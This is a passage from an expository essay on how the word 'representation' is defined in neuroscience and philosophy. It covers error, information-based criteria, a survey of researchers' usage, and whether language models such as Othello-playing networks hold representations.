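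Correlation alone doesn't define when a state misrepresents its input. The robot's neuron that fires on 80% of red trials also fires on 20% of blue ones. Those firings reduce its mutual information with the colour, but the formula doesn't classify them as mistakes. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing glasses that swap left and right, who reaches to the wrong side of an object. The person's visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as it did without the glasses.

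R has the same weakness because it also measures shared information. Suppose an experimenter secretly swaps the hidden cube for one of the other colour on 10% of trials. The memory neuron's R falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The neuron misrepresents the cube after a swap only if its function is to track the cube behind the screen. If its function is to record what the camera last detected, it is correct on every trial.

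Stricter definitions allow for error by specifying what a state is for. In the usable sense, the observer assumes a task. If a brain area's assumed task is to help recognise people, its response to an electrical socket that looks like a face is an error. Without that assumption, the disjunction problem returns, and the area could be correctly representing "faces or sockets". In the used sense, a state is in error if it causes behaviour that would only be appropriate in other circumstances, as when someone grasps at an object that isn't there. Baker and colleagues also allow for misuse, where the information is correct but the system acts on it wrongly. This may better describe the person wearing the glasses.

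Dretske's account also allows for error. If learning recruited the neuron because it indicated the tone, its firing is an error when there is no tone. But if a door always clicked at the same time as the tone, the account has the same difficulty as it does with the frog's fly signal.

### What researchers ask for and what they say

Pohl and colleagues take a more practical approach. They set out four things neuroscientists try to show when they claim that a response r represents a feature s. The response should be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that it passes information about the feature on to other processes. The measures of sensitivity and specificity differ only in what they divide by:

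sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. For example, some of the robot's neurons recorded both the cube's colour and an unrelated random turn of the eye. They held all of the one bit of information about the colour, so their sensitivity was 1, but that was only one of the two bits of variation in their state, so their specificity was 0.5. They weren't functional with respect to colour, because the colour didn't affect the turn.

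These scores depend on how finely the observer describes the feature. Suppose a neuron distinguishes only between ripe and unripe apples. If the observer records just those two categories, and they are equally common, the neuron's sensitivity is 1. If the observer instead records eight equally common degrees of ripeness, four ripe and four unripe, the same neuron provides one bit out of three, and its sensitivity falls to 0.33.

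Invariance guards against mistaking one feature for a correlated one, such as redness for ripeness. An observer can test for invariance with stimuli in which the two features are uncorrelated.

None of the four criteria requires the state to work when the stimulus is absent. A neuron that passes colour from the camera to the rest of the robot could meet all of them and still have an R of zero. Pohl and colleagues would have good evidence that the neuron represents colour, but a strict follower of Haugeland would deny it. More data about the neuron wouldn't settle this, because they would be disagreeing about the definition of representation.

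Favela and Machery analysed survey answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers to find out how researchers apply the word "representation". Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures of things such as faces. They then rated how far they agreed that the activity represented the pictures, carried information about them, responded to them and so on.

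A large majority of those surveyed said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged a particular brain response, they were on average neutral about whether it represented the stimulus. Most individual answers were also near the middle, so the neutral average didn't come from two opposed camps. The scientists were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

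Whether the response came from one neuron or a whole brain area made little difference. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the response was to faces alone than when it was to faces and houses, but this distinction had no clear effect on neuroscientists. Adding that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on willingness to say "represents". When an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, both groups tended to reject the idea that it had made an error.

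Favela and Machery suggest that the concept may be too imprecise to distinguish a representation from a natural sign such as tree rings. This may be too harsh, since a participant might reasonably be neutral when a short description doesn't give enough evidence, and a single response to a house could be noise. The result about the larger network also doesn't count against Dretske, because participants were told that the area had a role in a network, but not that learning or evolution had given it that role because of what it indicated.

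### The debate over language models

Some critics argue that language models amount to very large look-up tables with some randomness added, and that they don't process representations as animals do. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations do drive part of their behaviour. He agrees with Ramsey that machine learning researchers use the word too freely, often for anything that lies between input and output. He therefore proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature:

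- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it, even if it is unsuccessful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they still have a map.

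The Othello network's record of the board seems to meet these conditions. Probes could decode it, and editing it changed the predicted moves, even for boards that a look-up table of real games wouldn't contain.

The decoupling view gives a less clear answer, because the answer depends on what counts as a language model's sensors. If S is the whole prompt, it normally determines the activations exactly. H(M|S) is zero, so every internal state has an R of zero, including the record of the board. If S is only the latest move, the record's R can be well above zero, because one move doesn't determine the rest of the board. But a transformer can draw on every earlier move at each step, so it is debatable whether those moves count as memory or as current input.

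Even if researchers agreed that language models have representations, that wouldn't settle whether the models understand anything. Baker and colleagues report that many researchers deny that the models understand, even though the models may have representations in all three senses. Yetman leaves open whether the models represent the world or only features of text. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might represent a place or only the way people write about it, and replacing them could change the model's answer in either case.
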